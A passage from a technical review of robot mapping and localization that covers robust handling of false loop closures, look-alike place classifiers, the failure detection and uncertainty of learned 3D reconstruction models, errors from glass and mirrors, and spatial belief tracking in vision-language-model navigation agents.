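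Switchable constraints, a method by Sünderhauf and Protzel, give each loop closure a variable s between 0 and 1 that multiplies its residual. The optimizer can lower s to weaken the loop closure, but it pays a penalty for doing so. Dynamic covariance scaling, by Agarwal and colleagues, computes the factor directly:

s = min(1, 2Φ / (Φ + χ²)).

Here χ² is the squared disagreement between the loop closure and the current estimate, divided by the loop closure's variance, and Φ is a tuning parameter. At the look-alike doorway, the disagreement is 3 m, or 30 of the match's standard deviations, so χ² is 900. With Φ = 1, s is about 0.002 and the match has almost no effect.

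That is the right outcome here, but the formula uses only the size of the disagreement, so a true loop closure that would correct 3 m of drift gets the same factor of 0.002. Tests by Lajoie and colleagues suggest that true loop closures are suppressed this way in practice. They added false loop closures to CSAIL, a standard indoor recording on which odometry alone had an average error of 1.45 m. Switchable constraints left an error of 1.46 m, and so did dynamic covariance scaling with the recommended Φ = 1. With Φ = 100, the error fell to 0.05 m. On another recording, no tested value of Φ brought the error below 0.12 m, while the best method reached 0.04 m.

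Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) add in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* that both methods assume the noise on good measurements is Gaussian, which is often untrue of real sensors.

Both methods also depend on a starting estimate, usually from odometry. If that estimate has drifted too far, they can discard the true loop closures and keep the drift. Graduated non-convexity avoids this dependence by starting with a smoothed version of the cost that is easier to minimize, then gradually restoring the truncated shape. It alternates between solving a weighted least-squares problem and updating the weights, as described in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019). A faster variant in *Efficient Graduated Non-Convexity for Pose Graph Optimization* (2023) kept a coherent trajectory despite injected false loop closures, under conditions where riSAM, a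 competing robust solver, tended to fail.

Graduated non-convexity still assumes that true measurements fit together better than false ones, which isn't the case at the doorway. With a limit of c² = 3.84, the penalty is 2.24 for keeping the false match and 3.84 for discarding it, so even a perfect optimizer would keep it.

### When false matches agree

Pairwise consistency checks compare loop closures with each other. Suppose two loop closures both link an early stretch of the route to a late one. The software follows the first to the late stretch, moves along that stretch by odometry, returns by the second, and uses odometry again to reach the starting pose. If both loop closures are right, these movements cancel out, apart from noise. The software tests every pair this way and keeps the largest set in which every pair passes, called a maximum clique. *Kimera* combines this test with a check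 of each loop closure against odometry.

The method assumes that the largest agreeing set is the true one, which can fail in a corridor with identical doors every 3 m. Suppose that on its second trip the robot mistakes five doors for the next door along. All five matches imply the same 3 m shift, so they agree with each other. If the robot also makes two correct matches, at a noticeboard and a lift, the five false matches still form the largest agreeing set.

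A truncated cost gives the same result, even with better odometry. If the odometry is good to 1 m, a single false match scores 9 / 1.01, or 8.9, and the optimizer discards it. With five false and two true matches, and a cost of 3.84 for each discarded match, the totals are:

| Solution | Cost of bending the odometry | Cost of discarded matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five false matches | 9.0 | 2 × 3.84 = 7.7 | 16.7 |
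| Keep the two true matches | 0 | 5 × 3.84 = 19.2 | 19.2 |

The optimizer converges to the false solution because it treats the five matches as independent evidence, when all five result from one mistake. Checking each match against odometry would catch the false matches here, but not if the odometry's standard deviation were 2 m.

Lajoie and colleagues point out that false matches usually come in such groups, because a robot passes through a look-alike area over several consecutive images. Their method changes the function the optimizer minimizes by adding a term that favours keeping or discarding neighbouring loop closures together. In simulations where up to half of the loop closures were false and came in groups, the method discarded every false one and kept every true one. Without the added term, a few false ones remained. However, the term favours keeping a group as much as discarding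 it, so it would not change which solution in the table comes out best.

Robust optimizers have had mixed results. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), a study of teams of rovers, describes pairwise consistency and graduated non-convexity as very effective against perceptual aliasing, but insufficient when a rover sends deliberately misleading data. Yu and colleagues found that several robust optimizers failed to recover the trajectory from the simulated hotel recording, even offline with all the data. They attribute these failures to the high share of false loop closures.

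### What a certificate of optimality guarantees

Pose-graph optimization problems can have many local minima, solutions that no small change improves but that are not the best overall. An ordinary optimizer may stop at one without any sign that a better solution exists. Certifiably optimal methods address this problem.

Lajoie and colleagues replace the original problem with a semidefinite relaxation, an easier problem that drops some of the constraints. The relaxation's minimum is never higher than the original's, so it is a lower bound. If an estimate's objective value equals this bound, no better solution exists. If the value is higher, it exceeds the best possible value by at most the difference between it and the bound. When the relaxed solution also satisfies the dropped constraints, it solves the original problem exactly.

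This certificate shows that a solution has the lowest possible cost, not that the robot's estimated position is correct. At the look-alike doorway, a certified solver could correctly prove that 2.24 is the lowest possible cost while the robot is 3 m from its estimated position. An engineer could lower the limit c² below 2.24 so that the true solution has the lowest cost, but this would also discard about 13% of true loop closures.

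A certificate still helps with diagnosis. If a certified solution is wrong, the error comes from the measurements or the cost function, not from the search for a minimum.

### Keeping several hypotheses

The software can keep both doorways as possibilities instead of choosing one. Suppose the map contains both doorways and the camera image fits them equally well. The odometry, with its standard deviation of 2 m, then makes the true doorway e^(2.24/2), or about 3, times as likely as the other. The robot has a 75% chance of being at the true doorway and a 25% chance of being at the other. A planner given these numbers could send the robot to read a door number.

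This approach assumes that the true place is among the candidates. If the robot sees a doorway it has never mapped, the software also needs a hypothesis that the doorway is new. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With two candidates each, 20 ambiguous matches give about a million possible maps. Practical systems must drop most of these maps and may drop the right one.

Max-mixtures, a method by Olson and Agarwal, reduces computation by using only the best-fitting candidate for each measurement at the current estimate. The optimizer can switch candidates as the estimate changes, but it still returns a single trajectory, with no record of the 25% chance that the other doorway was the right one.

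### Classifiers for look-alike places

Places that look identical often differ in small details, such as a sign or the view through a window. In *Doppelgangers*, Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to use such details to judge whether two images show the same surface. They collected photos of landmarks from Wikimedia Commons, where categories such as "North facade" helped them label pairs automatically. The network receives the two images, along with masks that show where their features match and where they do not. An unmatched sculpture on an otherwise matching facade is evidence that the images show different places.

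The classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 93.8%, compared with 80.3% for the best method based on counting matches. Cai and colleagues also used the classifier to filter image pairs for COLMAP, a program that builds 3D models from photos. They tested this on 16 scenes chosen for their repeated structures. COLMAP failed on all 16 without the filter and reconstructed 12 correctly with it.

The classifier did much worse on photos unlike those it was trained on. In *Doppelgangers++*, Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested it on street-level photos, where its ROC-AUC was 58%, close to guessing. Their own classifier, which uses internal features of MASt3R, scored 94% after training on the same landmark photos. Adding everyday scenes to the training data raised this to 96%. MASt3R's own 3D output often merges look-alike places, even though its internal features contain enough information to separate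 them.

In *XDG*, Chen, Southall and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers trained on both landmarks and everyday scenes. Recall here is the share of true matches that a classifier keeps when 99% of the matches it accepts are correct.

| Classifier | ROC-AUC, landmarks | Recall, landmarks | ROC-AUC, everyday scenes | Recall, everyday scenes | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgangers | 94.7% | 61.4% | 92.1% | 62.3% | 178–192 ms |
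| Doppelgangers++ | 98.1% | 64.2% | 99.0% | 90.1% | 115–118 ms |
| XDG | 97.5% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 90.5% | 34 ms |

Half of the test pairs are true matches, but a robot in a building full of identical doors may see ten false candidates for every true one. At the same threshold, that ratio would lower XDG's precision on everyday scenes from 99% to about 91%.

Looking at more than two images at once has brought mixed results. In *MVDG*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on VGGT, a 3D reconstruction network that can merge look-alike views when it receives only two images. Their classifier labelled 94.4% of everyday pairs correctly, compared with 93.6% for Doppelgangers++, but only 88.9% of landmark pairs, compared with 93.7%. They suspect that inconsistent labels in the landmark dataset contributed to the lower score.

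Removing suspicious matches can also make a reconstruction worse. Chen and colleagues tested two filters, Doppelgangers++ and XDG, on WRIVA, a set of 34 image sequences taken from varied heights and viewpoints. Both filters raised a pose accuracy score from 29% to 45% with the reconstruction program GLUEMAP, but lowered it from 31% to 26% with another program, COLMAP. COLMAP probably found few reliable matches to begin with, so filtering left too few to connect the images. XDG was also clearly less accurate than Doppelgangers++ on a large indoor scene, the kind of setting in which many robots work.

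Some places look too alike to distinguish from images alone. Xiao and colleagues' classifier fails on some nearly indistinguishable pairs. *Ground-to-Satellite Localization in Unconstrained Image Collections for 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reports that highly repetitive scenes often keep false links even after look-alike filtering. Its method matches the ground images to satellite images to resolve these links. An indoor robot needs a different external reference, such as a wall marker or a radio beacon.

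## Do learned 3D reconstruction models know when their geometry is wrong?

Feed-forward 3D reconstruction models replace much of the classical mapping pipeline with one neural network that turns images directly into camera poses and scene geometry. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the most widely used of these models, VGGT, on a large collection of real and synthetic scenes. VGGT outputs a confidence value for every pixel but none for the camera poses. Its internal features contain much better evidence of a wrong pose than its outputs do.

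### From images to cameras and points

VGGT accepts one to a few hundred images. It cuts each image into small patches, converts every patch into a vector of numbers called a token, and adds one camera token per image. The tokens then pass through 24 pairs of layers. In each pair, one layer passes information only between tokens from the same image, and the other passes it between tokens from all the images.

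The last stage has several output heads. The camera head converts the camera tokens into nine numbers per image: four for rotation, three for position and two for the field of view. Other heads output a depth map, which gives each pixel's distance from its own camera, and a point map, which gives each pixel's 3D coordinates relative to the first camera. All distances are relative, because Wang and colleagues rescaled every training scene to a standard size. A robot needs another measurement, such as wheel odometry, to convert them to metres.

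VGGT processes ten images in about 0.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Bundle adjustment, the classical refinement step, adjusts camera poses and 3D points together until the points line up with the images. Adding it increased the total time to 1.8 seconds and raised VGGT's camera accuracy score on RealEstate10K, a set of property videos, from 85.3 to 93.5. A more accurate successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), raised the strictest camera score on Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film, from 22.5 to 40.0.

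### What the confidence values measure

For a pixel with error e and confidence weight c, the training loss is, in simplified form,

c·e − α ln c,

where α is a fixed setting. The first term penalizes high confidence where the error is large, and the second stops the network from lowering c everywhere. The loss is smallest at c = α/e. With α = 0.2, the best weight is 2 where the expected error is 0.1, and 0.5 where it is 0.4. The confidence is therefore a learned guess at the size of a pixel's error, on a scale without units.

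The camera loss has no such weight. It only compares each predicted pose with the true one, so training never rewards the network for flagging uncertain poses.

High per-pixel confidence can be justified even when the estimated camera pose is badly wrong. For example, a robot might photograph a doorway from two directions and produce two depth maps that are both accurate to 2 cm. If the network's estimate of the rotation between the cameras is off by 20°, a wall 3 m from the second camera is placed about 1 m from its true position. The depth confidence covers only the 2 cm depth error. Point-map confidence is indirectly related to the pose, because the point map places pixels from both images in one coordinate frame.

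Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, measured the effect on 15 scenes from DTU, a dataset of objects photographed by a robot arm. They counted a point as accurate if it lay within 1 mm of the reference surface, and as confident if its uncertainty was below the median. Of the confident points from the point map, 80.6% were accurate, compared with only 48.5% of those from depth maps combined with the predicted cameras. They suspect that the missing camera uncertainty is the main cause.

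The point map's confidence was not a reliable way to filter out inaccurate points either. Only 61.2% of them fell in the less confident half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. VGGT also gave very low confidence to the windows of a miniature building, although they contained no real glass and it had reconstructed them almost as accurately as the rest of the building. Hillemann and colleagues think the model had learned that windows are usually difficult to reconstruct.

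### Pose failures on 903 difficult image pairs

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested whether the network's internal features reveal when its pose estimate is wrong. The test used HardMatch, a benchmark of deliberately difficult image pairs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, or a photograph and a drawing. After standard filtering, 903 pairs in 97 categories remained.

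HardMatch has no true camera poses, but people have marked about 11 matching points in each image pair. Given the two camera poses, the match for a point in one image must lie on a particular line in the other. Srinivasan and Nordström measured how far the marked points lay from the lines implied by VGGT's cameras. They counted a pair as a failure if the median distance exceeded 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs with this limit, 63.7% with a limit of 10 pixels, and 25.1% with a limit of 100 pixels.

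They then left VGGT unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal features. For the probe's input, they averaged the tokens of both images and reduced the result to 128 numbers. They trained the probe on labelled failures in some categories and tested it only on others, then repeated the experiment on π³, a similar network.

| Predictor of pose failure (ROC-AUC) | VGGT | π³ |
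|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 79.7% | 62.2% |
| Classifier trained on all outputs | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| Probe, before the images exchange information | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Probe, last layer that combines the images | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Own confidence, most confident half of pairs | 69.9% | 52.8% |
| Probe, most confident half of pairs | 90.0% | 92.7% |

At its standard threshold, the VGGT probe caught 87.6% of failures, and 78.9% of its alarms were correct. VGGT's own confidence, set to flag about as many pairs, caught 68.3% of failures, and 61.4% of its alarms were correct. The probe scored close to 50% with shuffled labels, which is evidence against a leak between training and test data. Using only image size and shape also gave a score near 50%.

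Confident failures matter most to a robot because nothing in the model's output marks them. VGGT's confidence does separate easy pairs from hard ones, with the failure rate falling from 64% in the least confident quarter to 6% in the most confident. Within each quarter, though, confidence distinguished failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of only 47% to 64%, compared with 82% to 92% for the probe. In the most confident half, 12.2% of pairs still failed. On the aerial and ground views of the gate, VGGT's confidence was higher than on 74% of all pairs, yet its error was 141 pixels. The probe gave that pair a failure score of 0.83. The probe also misses some failures. On one pair with an extreme difference in zoom, its score was only 0.17, although the error was 115 pixels.

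### Where the evidence appears, and where it is lost

Srinivasan and Nordström trained a separate probe on every layer. In the first stage, where VGGT processes each image alone, no probe scored above 65.2%. Scores stayed about that low through the first ten blocks of the stage that combines the images, then rose from 69% after block 11 to 93% after block 15. So the evidence the probes use is about how the two images fit together, and the network computes it in a few middle layers.

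The camera token still contains the evidence when it enters the camera head, and a probe at that point scores 93.2%. But the head can output only one pose. Suppose the features fit one orientation with a probability of 60% and a very different one with a probability of 40%. Under a loss that grows in proportion to large errors, the head usually does best by outputting the more likely orientation. It then outputs the same nine numbers as it would if that orientation had a probability of 99%, so the output doesn't show that another orientation was plausible.

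Srinivasan and Nordström similarly suggest that the features retain signs of inconsistent views which the camera head discards, but they call this explanation only plausible. The probe also learned from labelled failures. Its success shows that the features contain the information, but not that VGGT uses it.

π³ gave the same pattern, but it is not an independent second case. According to *π³* (2025), its developers started from VGGT's trained weights, and they trained its confidence head last, with the rest of the network frozen. The two networks agreed on which pairs failed in 81% of cases. Given their failure rates, unrelated failures would produce 55% agreement, and the 81% implies that π³ also fails on about 72% of VGGT's failures. Running both networks and comparing their failures would therefore be a weaker check than two independent systems.

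### Using the probe, and its limits

A system that can decline to answer needs only a good ranking of its predictions by reliability. When Srinivasan and Nordström kept the half of the pairs that the probe ranked as most reliable, 3.8% of them were failures, compared with 12.4% for the half with the highest VGGT confidence.

The probe also worked on some data it was not trained on. On 1,262 pairs of landmark photos from PhotoTourism, it detected rotation errors above 15° with a ROC-AUC of 97.5%, compared with 90.6% for confidence. Most of these failures involved photos that barely overlapped, but the probe seems to detect more than low overlap. Among the barely overlapping pairs, it scored 89.5%, compared with 75.7% for the true amount of overlap. There were only 22 failures in total, so these figures are imprecise.

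When failures are this rare, most of the probe's alarms would also be false. At its standard threshold, the probe flagged about 13% of good pairs on HardMatch. If its error rates stayed the same on PhotoTourism, where 1.7% of pairs fail, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

Indoors, how well the HardMatch probe transferred depended on the type of error. On ScanNet-1500, a set of indoor image pairs, it scored 79.5% for rotation errors above 5°, compared with 58.7% for confidence. For overall pose errors above 15°, it scored 44.2%, worse than guessing. Nearly all of those errors were in the direction of a small camera movement, which is hard to determine from images. When the cameras were less than 10 cm apart, VGGT got the direction wrong by more than 15° on 47% of pairs. A new probe trained on ScanNet detected these errors with a ROC-AUC of 91.0%, so the features contain evidence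 of the errors that the HardMatch probe does not extract.

This weakness matters for odometry because consecutive frames from a slow robot are often only centimetres apart. A 15° error over a 10 cm movement puts the estimated camera position off by only 2.6 cm, but such errors can add up.

Two attempts to use the probe in a larger system helped little. The first sent doubtful pairs to LoMa, a dedicated image matcher, but LoMa was almost never worse than VGGT, so a system could use it for every pair. The second dropped the 10% of links that the probe rated least reliable before averaging camera rotations. This reduced the mean error only from 0.70° to 0.66°, because fewer than 2% of links were badly wrong and the averaging method already reduced their influence.

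Giving VGGT more images removed most failures. On the same 2,304 PhotoTourism pairs, the share with rotation errors above 5° fell from 3.6% with two images at a time to 0.3% with 16. On the few failures that remained with four or more images, the probe was no longer clearly better than confidence.

### When refinement makes a pose worse

A robot could use bundle adjustment to refine a doubtful pose, but this can make the pose less accurate. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compared VGGT's poses before and after refinement, using a score out of 100 that rewards poses within 30° of the truth. Indoors, refining every pose raised the score from 51.6 to 53.6. On outdoor scenes with extreme viewpoint changes, it lowered the score from 60.3 to 38.4. Images that barely overlap share too few points to determine the camera poses, so refinement can make them worse.

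GeoCond is a small add-on network that estimates the uncertainty of each relative pose and selects which poses to refine. Its main inputs are seven numbers computed from one run of VGGT. Four describe the geometry: the overlap between the images, the distance between the cameras, the rotation between them, and the parallax (the angle between the two lines of sight to the same point). Two measure how much the camera head's output changed over its internal iterations, and the last is the average depth confidence.

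GeoCond is trained without true poses, using the spread in VGGT's relative pose estimates across six runs on the same images in different orders. The true relative pose does not depend on the order, so a large spread indicates an unstable prediction. GeoCond learns to predict this spread from a single run.

On outdoor scenes, GeoCond ranked pose errors better than VGGT's confidence did, with a ranking error of 0.20 compared with 0.32, where 0 means a perfect order. Indoors the difference was small, at 0.17 compared with 0.19. The paper presents poor viewing geometry as a primary cause of failure, and the median outdoor error was 44.2° at low parallax but 3.3° at high parallax. However, most of the useful signal comes from how VGGT behaves on an image pair. The two correction measures and the confidence together gave an outdoor ranking error of 0.25, while the four geometric inputs alone gave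 0.36.

The decision on when to refine transferred less well than the ranking. After training on indoor scenes only, GeoCond requested refinement for 70% of outdoor pairs, and the pose score dropped below 48. Training on both kinds of scene raised the score to 58.4, still below the 60.3 achieved without any refinement. The GeoCond paper describes keeping VGGT's original pose as the safer choice in an unfamiliar setting.

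Unlike the HardMatch probe, GeoCond improved rotation averaging. Weighting each link by its predicted uncertainty lowered the median error on outdoor scenes from 15.1° to 12.7°, although the confidence intervals overlap. Badly wrong links were much more common in those scenes than in the PhotoTourism graphs, so there was more room for improvement.

### Wide viewpoints and unrelated images

*When Wider Views Fail* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks on ten images taken along an arc around a building, widening the arc from 30° to a full circle. The table gives an F-score that combines how much of the building each network reconstructed with how much of its output was correct. The first score is for a building in Toronto, and the second is for the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco.

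| Arc | VGGT | Pi3X (an extension of π³) | VGGT-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 77% / 54% | 86% / 75% | 81% / 78% |
| 90° | 66% / 61% | 53% / 81% | 85% / 82% |
| 180° | 10% / 20% | 15% / 26% | 82% / 91% |
| 360° | 24% / 9% | 15% / 15% | 86% / 95% |

At wide angles, VGGT and Pi3X produced several displaced copies of the same building. Individual facades often remained recognizable, so a map could look plausible up close and still contain walls where a robot should find open space. VGGT-Ω produced a single, intact building. However, the reference models also came from VGGT-Ω, which favours that network, and the test covers only two scenes rendered in Google Earth Studio. The test did not measure whether the networks' confidence fell when they produced displaced copies.

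Large lighting changes can also cause failures. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) finds that VGGT handles them well when they affect both images but fails more often when they affect only one. A robot faces this mismatch when it compares a night-time view with a daytime map.

Most of these networks also assume that all their input images show the same scene. *VGGT-μ* (Dillén, Nordström and colleagues, 2026) tested existing networks on images mixed from three scenes. Their pose scores fell by 26 to 37 percentage points because they fitted unrelated images into one coordinate frame. VGGT-μ, a smaller network trained on such mixtures, lost 2 points. It outputs a confidence for each pair of images and is trained to output zero when the two come from different scenes. As with look-alike doorways, this helps only if the images show some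 difference between the scenes.

### Glass, mirrors and bare walls

Glass causes errors in both depth sensors and neural networks. A depth camera often returns no reading from a glass door, or measures the room behind it. For *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 917 indoor images with glass and computed the true depth of each pane from its frame and other surfaces in the same plane. On the 316 images where the sensor was least accurate, four networks that estimate depth in metres had average errors of 26% to 50%.

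Their remedy combines the sensor with Depth Anything 3, a network that estimates the shape of a scene but not its size. Fitting the network's output to all sensor readings gave a 32% error on the difficult images, because the false readings on the glass distorted the fit. Fitting it to small patches, then keeping the fit that worked best over the whole image, reduced the error to 17%. The method fails if false readings cover most of the image, or if the network itself places the surface behind the glass.

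Zheng and colleagues also recorded a building lobby with a phone and planned a route through each of the resulting maps, though no robot drove the routes. The planner treated the glass doors as open space in the map made from raw sensor data but avoided them in the corrected map.

A single image may not contain enough information to distinguish a real corridor from its reflection in a mirror or a picture of it on a screen, because all three can look identical. In *Less Than Meets the Eye*, Ul Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) tested twelve networks that estimate depth from one image on 123 photos of mirrors. On average, the networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass in 36.9% of the photos.

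Networks that combine several images have similar trouble. In one example from *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026), DUSt3R turns a mirror into a hole, while π³ and Depth Anything 3 alternate between a hole and a flat surface. False depth can also cause errors in software that uses it. In *When Depth Lies* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B judged collision risk in images with mirrors. Adding depth maps to the images lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 36.0%. In scenes without reflections, depth maps changed its accuracy at judging spatial relations by less than one percentage point.

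Moving the camera can separate some of these possibilities. If the camera moves 20 cm sideways, a screen 2 m away shifts 5.7° in the view, but a real wall 6 m away shifts only 1.9°. Ul Karim and colleagues' method predicts the new view for each possibility and picks the movement that best separates them. If no available movement would separate them, it gives no answer. In simulation, one version of the method gave confident answers on 76.4% of the unresolvable scenes when it had to answer, and on none when it could withhold an answer.

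Results on real photos of screens and printed pictures were weaker. One camera movement reduced the median surface error from 4.35% to 2.98%. But where the two explanations implied clearly different surfaces, the method chose correctly in only 64.4% of cases. Every error was mistaking a flat panel for a real scene with depth, which is the more dangerous mistake for a robot. The test took its camera movements from existing photos instead of having a robot choose them.

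A clear glass pane is even harder to detect, because the scene behind it shifts almost exactly as it would without the glass when the camera moves. In the basic simulation, no camera movement could reveal the pane. When faint reflections were added to the simulation, camera movement could reveal it in 22.7% of the glass scenes.

There is less evidence on bare walls. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026), which describes a mapping system built on VGGT, reports that some images from an empty four-bedroom house showed only a plain white wall. VGGT's reconstruction failed on these images, and the whole map diverged. The paper suggests adding a module to recover from lost tracking. This single case does not show how often such failures occur.

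### Uncertainty in radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

Some robots store a model of their surroundings that is designed to produce realistic images. One type, the neural radiance field, is a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. Software fits both types to photos by comparing rendered images with the originals.

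Much of the recent work measures uncertainty about colour. *QuantileGS* (2026) predicts an upper limit on each pixel's colour error, then uses conformal prediction to adjust that limit based on errors on held-out images. The limits are meant to hold for 90% of pixels. The adjustment raised the actual share from 69.6% to 89.6% on the LLFF dataset and from 80.1% to 92.1% on Mip-NeRF 360.

Calibration also depends on how well the model's assumptions fit the scene. In *DP-Splat* (2026), the predicted colour variance was within 2% of the actual squared error on synthetic data that matched those assumptions. On two standard test scenes that did not match them, it was 18% too high on one and 21% too low on the other.

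A robot's map can have the right colours and the wrong geometry. If it places a uniformly white wall 30 cm too far away, the rendered pixels are still white, so every pixel can satisfy a limit on colour error. Bayes' Rays is more relevant to collision avoidance because it estimates how far parts of a radiance field could shift without contradicting the photos. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) notes that this approach is hard to apply to Gaussian splatting, because splatting stores the scene as explicit blobs instead of in a network.

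### From image pairs to moving cameras

A robot can use a failure score to reject a pose, but a filter or pose graph also needs a covariance to weight the poses it keeps. *FoundationCov* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) trains small add-on networks to predict this covariance from the frozen features of VGGT, VGGT-Ω and Depth Anything 3, using the logarithmic score as the training loss.

On two datasets not used to train the add-ons, the median NEES for relative poses was between 0.71 and 1.13, where 1 is ideal. By contrast, the lidar filters that Rønning and colleagues tested had covariances hundreds to millions of times too small. The comparison is loose, because FoundationCov covers relative poses within a short group of images, while the lidar study evaluated positions along whole tracks. A median can also hide rare, very large errors.

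VGGT-μ also predicts a covariance, in inverse form, and is mildly overconfident. Dillén and colleagues trained this output only on pairs with errors below 5°, because a Gaussian distribution describes large errors poorly. A small covariance therefore does not by itself rule out a gross failure, which the separate pair confidence has to detect.

FoundationCov has come closest to being tested on a moving robot. Li, Fei and colleagues used its covariances in two complete SLAM systems and ran the systems on four sets of recordings. The average trajectory error fell by 45% overall and by 37% on EuRoC, which consists of drone flights. The HardMatch probe and GeoCond have been tested only on image pairs and small image sets, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues leave full SLAM trajectories to future work.

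Even the drone recordings test only estimation, because the flights were already over. The drone could not slow down or turn for a better view in response to a warning, or crash because of a missed failure.

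## Do agents run by vision-language models keep a correct picture of the space around them?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Some robots now use one to choose their movements. At each step, software sends the model a camera image, an instruction such as "go to the kitchen and stop by the sink", and often notes on recent steps. The model outputs an action such as "forward" or "turn left". Because the agent uses its picture of the space to choose where to go and look next, an error in that picture also affects what it sees afterwards.

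### Where the belief is stored

Unlike a mapping pipeline, a VLM agent may have no separate pose, covariance or map to inspect. Its belief about a room may exist only in its notes, the text it writes before each action, or its hidden activations. To examine that belief, researchers either ask the model to write down a map or train probes on its activations, as Srinivasan and Nordström did with VGGT.

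Probes have found rough maps in some agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the contents of grid cells from a language model's activations with about 70% accuracy. The approximate positions of the agent and the goal were easy to recover, but those of walls were not. The decoded map also became less accurate after the model reasoned about its next move.

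In *LCLA* (2026), linear probes could not recover the distance to the nearest obstacle from a navigation network's internal state. The network's steering direction still matched that of a teacher with access to the true geometry 84.3% of the time. The distance may be stored in a form that linear probes miss. In the grid study, a nonlinear probe reached 75.7% accuracy, while a linear one reached only 39.1%.

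Success rates are weak evidence of whether an agent's picture of the space around it is correct. A common test is R2R-CE, in which agents follow written directions through simulated buildings. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* that GPT-6 Astra, with no training for navigation, succeeded on 75.7% to 81.3% of a 100-route subset, depending on its reasoning effort. In a different simulated set-up, Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026) found in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* that the same model ended 36.0% of runs with an accepted stop at the goal. In another 16.0%, it was close enough to the goal when it ran out of steps, but had made no accepted stop.

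### A written map at every step

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write down their maps while exploring. The 100 simulated layouts each had three connected rooms and 12 objects. The agent had up to 20 steps in which to turn, look, or go to a visible object.

After each step, the model had to write two maps in a structured text format. The global map listed the position and facing direction of every object seen so far, relative to the starting point. The local map covered only the objects in view. Errors in the local map are perception errors. If an object's entry is right at first and gets worse later, the error is in memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran a text version of the same rooms, with descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near" instead of images.

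| Score | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final map | 32.2% | 52.1% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Perception: position of new objects | 72.4% | 68.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Perception: facing direction of new objects | 33.5% | 43.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stability of recorded positions | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Self-tracking: agent's position | 64.7% | 73.9% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
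| Self-tracking: agent's heading | 93.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Uncertainty: identifying unseen places | 53.7% | 70.2% | 64.5% | 79.2% |

With images, both models placed new objects fairly well but often misjudged which way the objects faced. The models also lost correct information. The stability score is the share of checks in which an object's entry was no worse than one step earlier. By this measure, GPT-5.2's recorded positions got worse in about 44% of checks with images, and in about a third even in the text version. The score does not measure how much worse they got.

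The models tracked their own heading well, but the test made this easy because they turned only in multiples of 90° and their movements had no wheel slip. The uncertainty score measures whether a model can tell seen from unseen space. The models saw an empty floor plan with marked points and had to pick the ones they had not yet observed. Unlike NEES, none of the scores compares a stated margin of error with the actual error.

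An error in a model's written map is evidence of a wrong belief but not proof, because the map may differ from the information the model actually uses. Both models answered about 95% of spatial questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues gave them the true map, so the format holds enough information. But when the models wrote their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the written map loses some of what the model has stored. The map's correctness still correlated with success on the questions, at 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro with images.

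The models' choice of where to look caused further errors. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to each newly discovered door and leave the current room partly unexplored. Its average score on the spatial questions was 46.0% when it explored on its own and 57.1% when it received observations collected by a simple script. Three people who explored five of the image-based layouts scored 96.4%.

### Beliefs that outlast a change

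Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models corrected an outdated map, by moving or turning four objects after the first exploration and sending the agent round again. For moved objects, they measured whether the remaining error still pointed towards the old position:

cos θ · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here θ is the angle between the remaining error and the direction from the object's true new position to its old recorded position, d is how far the model moved its entry, and σ is the model's typical position error. If the errors were not biased towards the old position, the average would be about 0. With images, the average was 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3 Pro; with text, it was 0.13 and 0.06.

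After an object was turned, GPT-5.2 still gave its old facing direction in 68.9% of cases with images and 5.5% with text. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 51.1% and 7.9%. A random choice among the four directions would repeat the old answer 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this failure to update "belief inertia", but weak perception probably contributes, because a model that cannot detect which way a chair faces has little basis for changing its answer.

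### Judging their own progress

An agent also needs to recognize whether its last action worked. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 100 household and office tasks in the TongSIM simulator. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. In about half of the runs, the simulator disturbed the task without warning, for example by making the agent drop an object.

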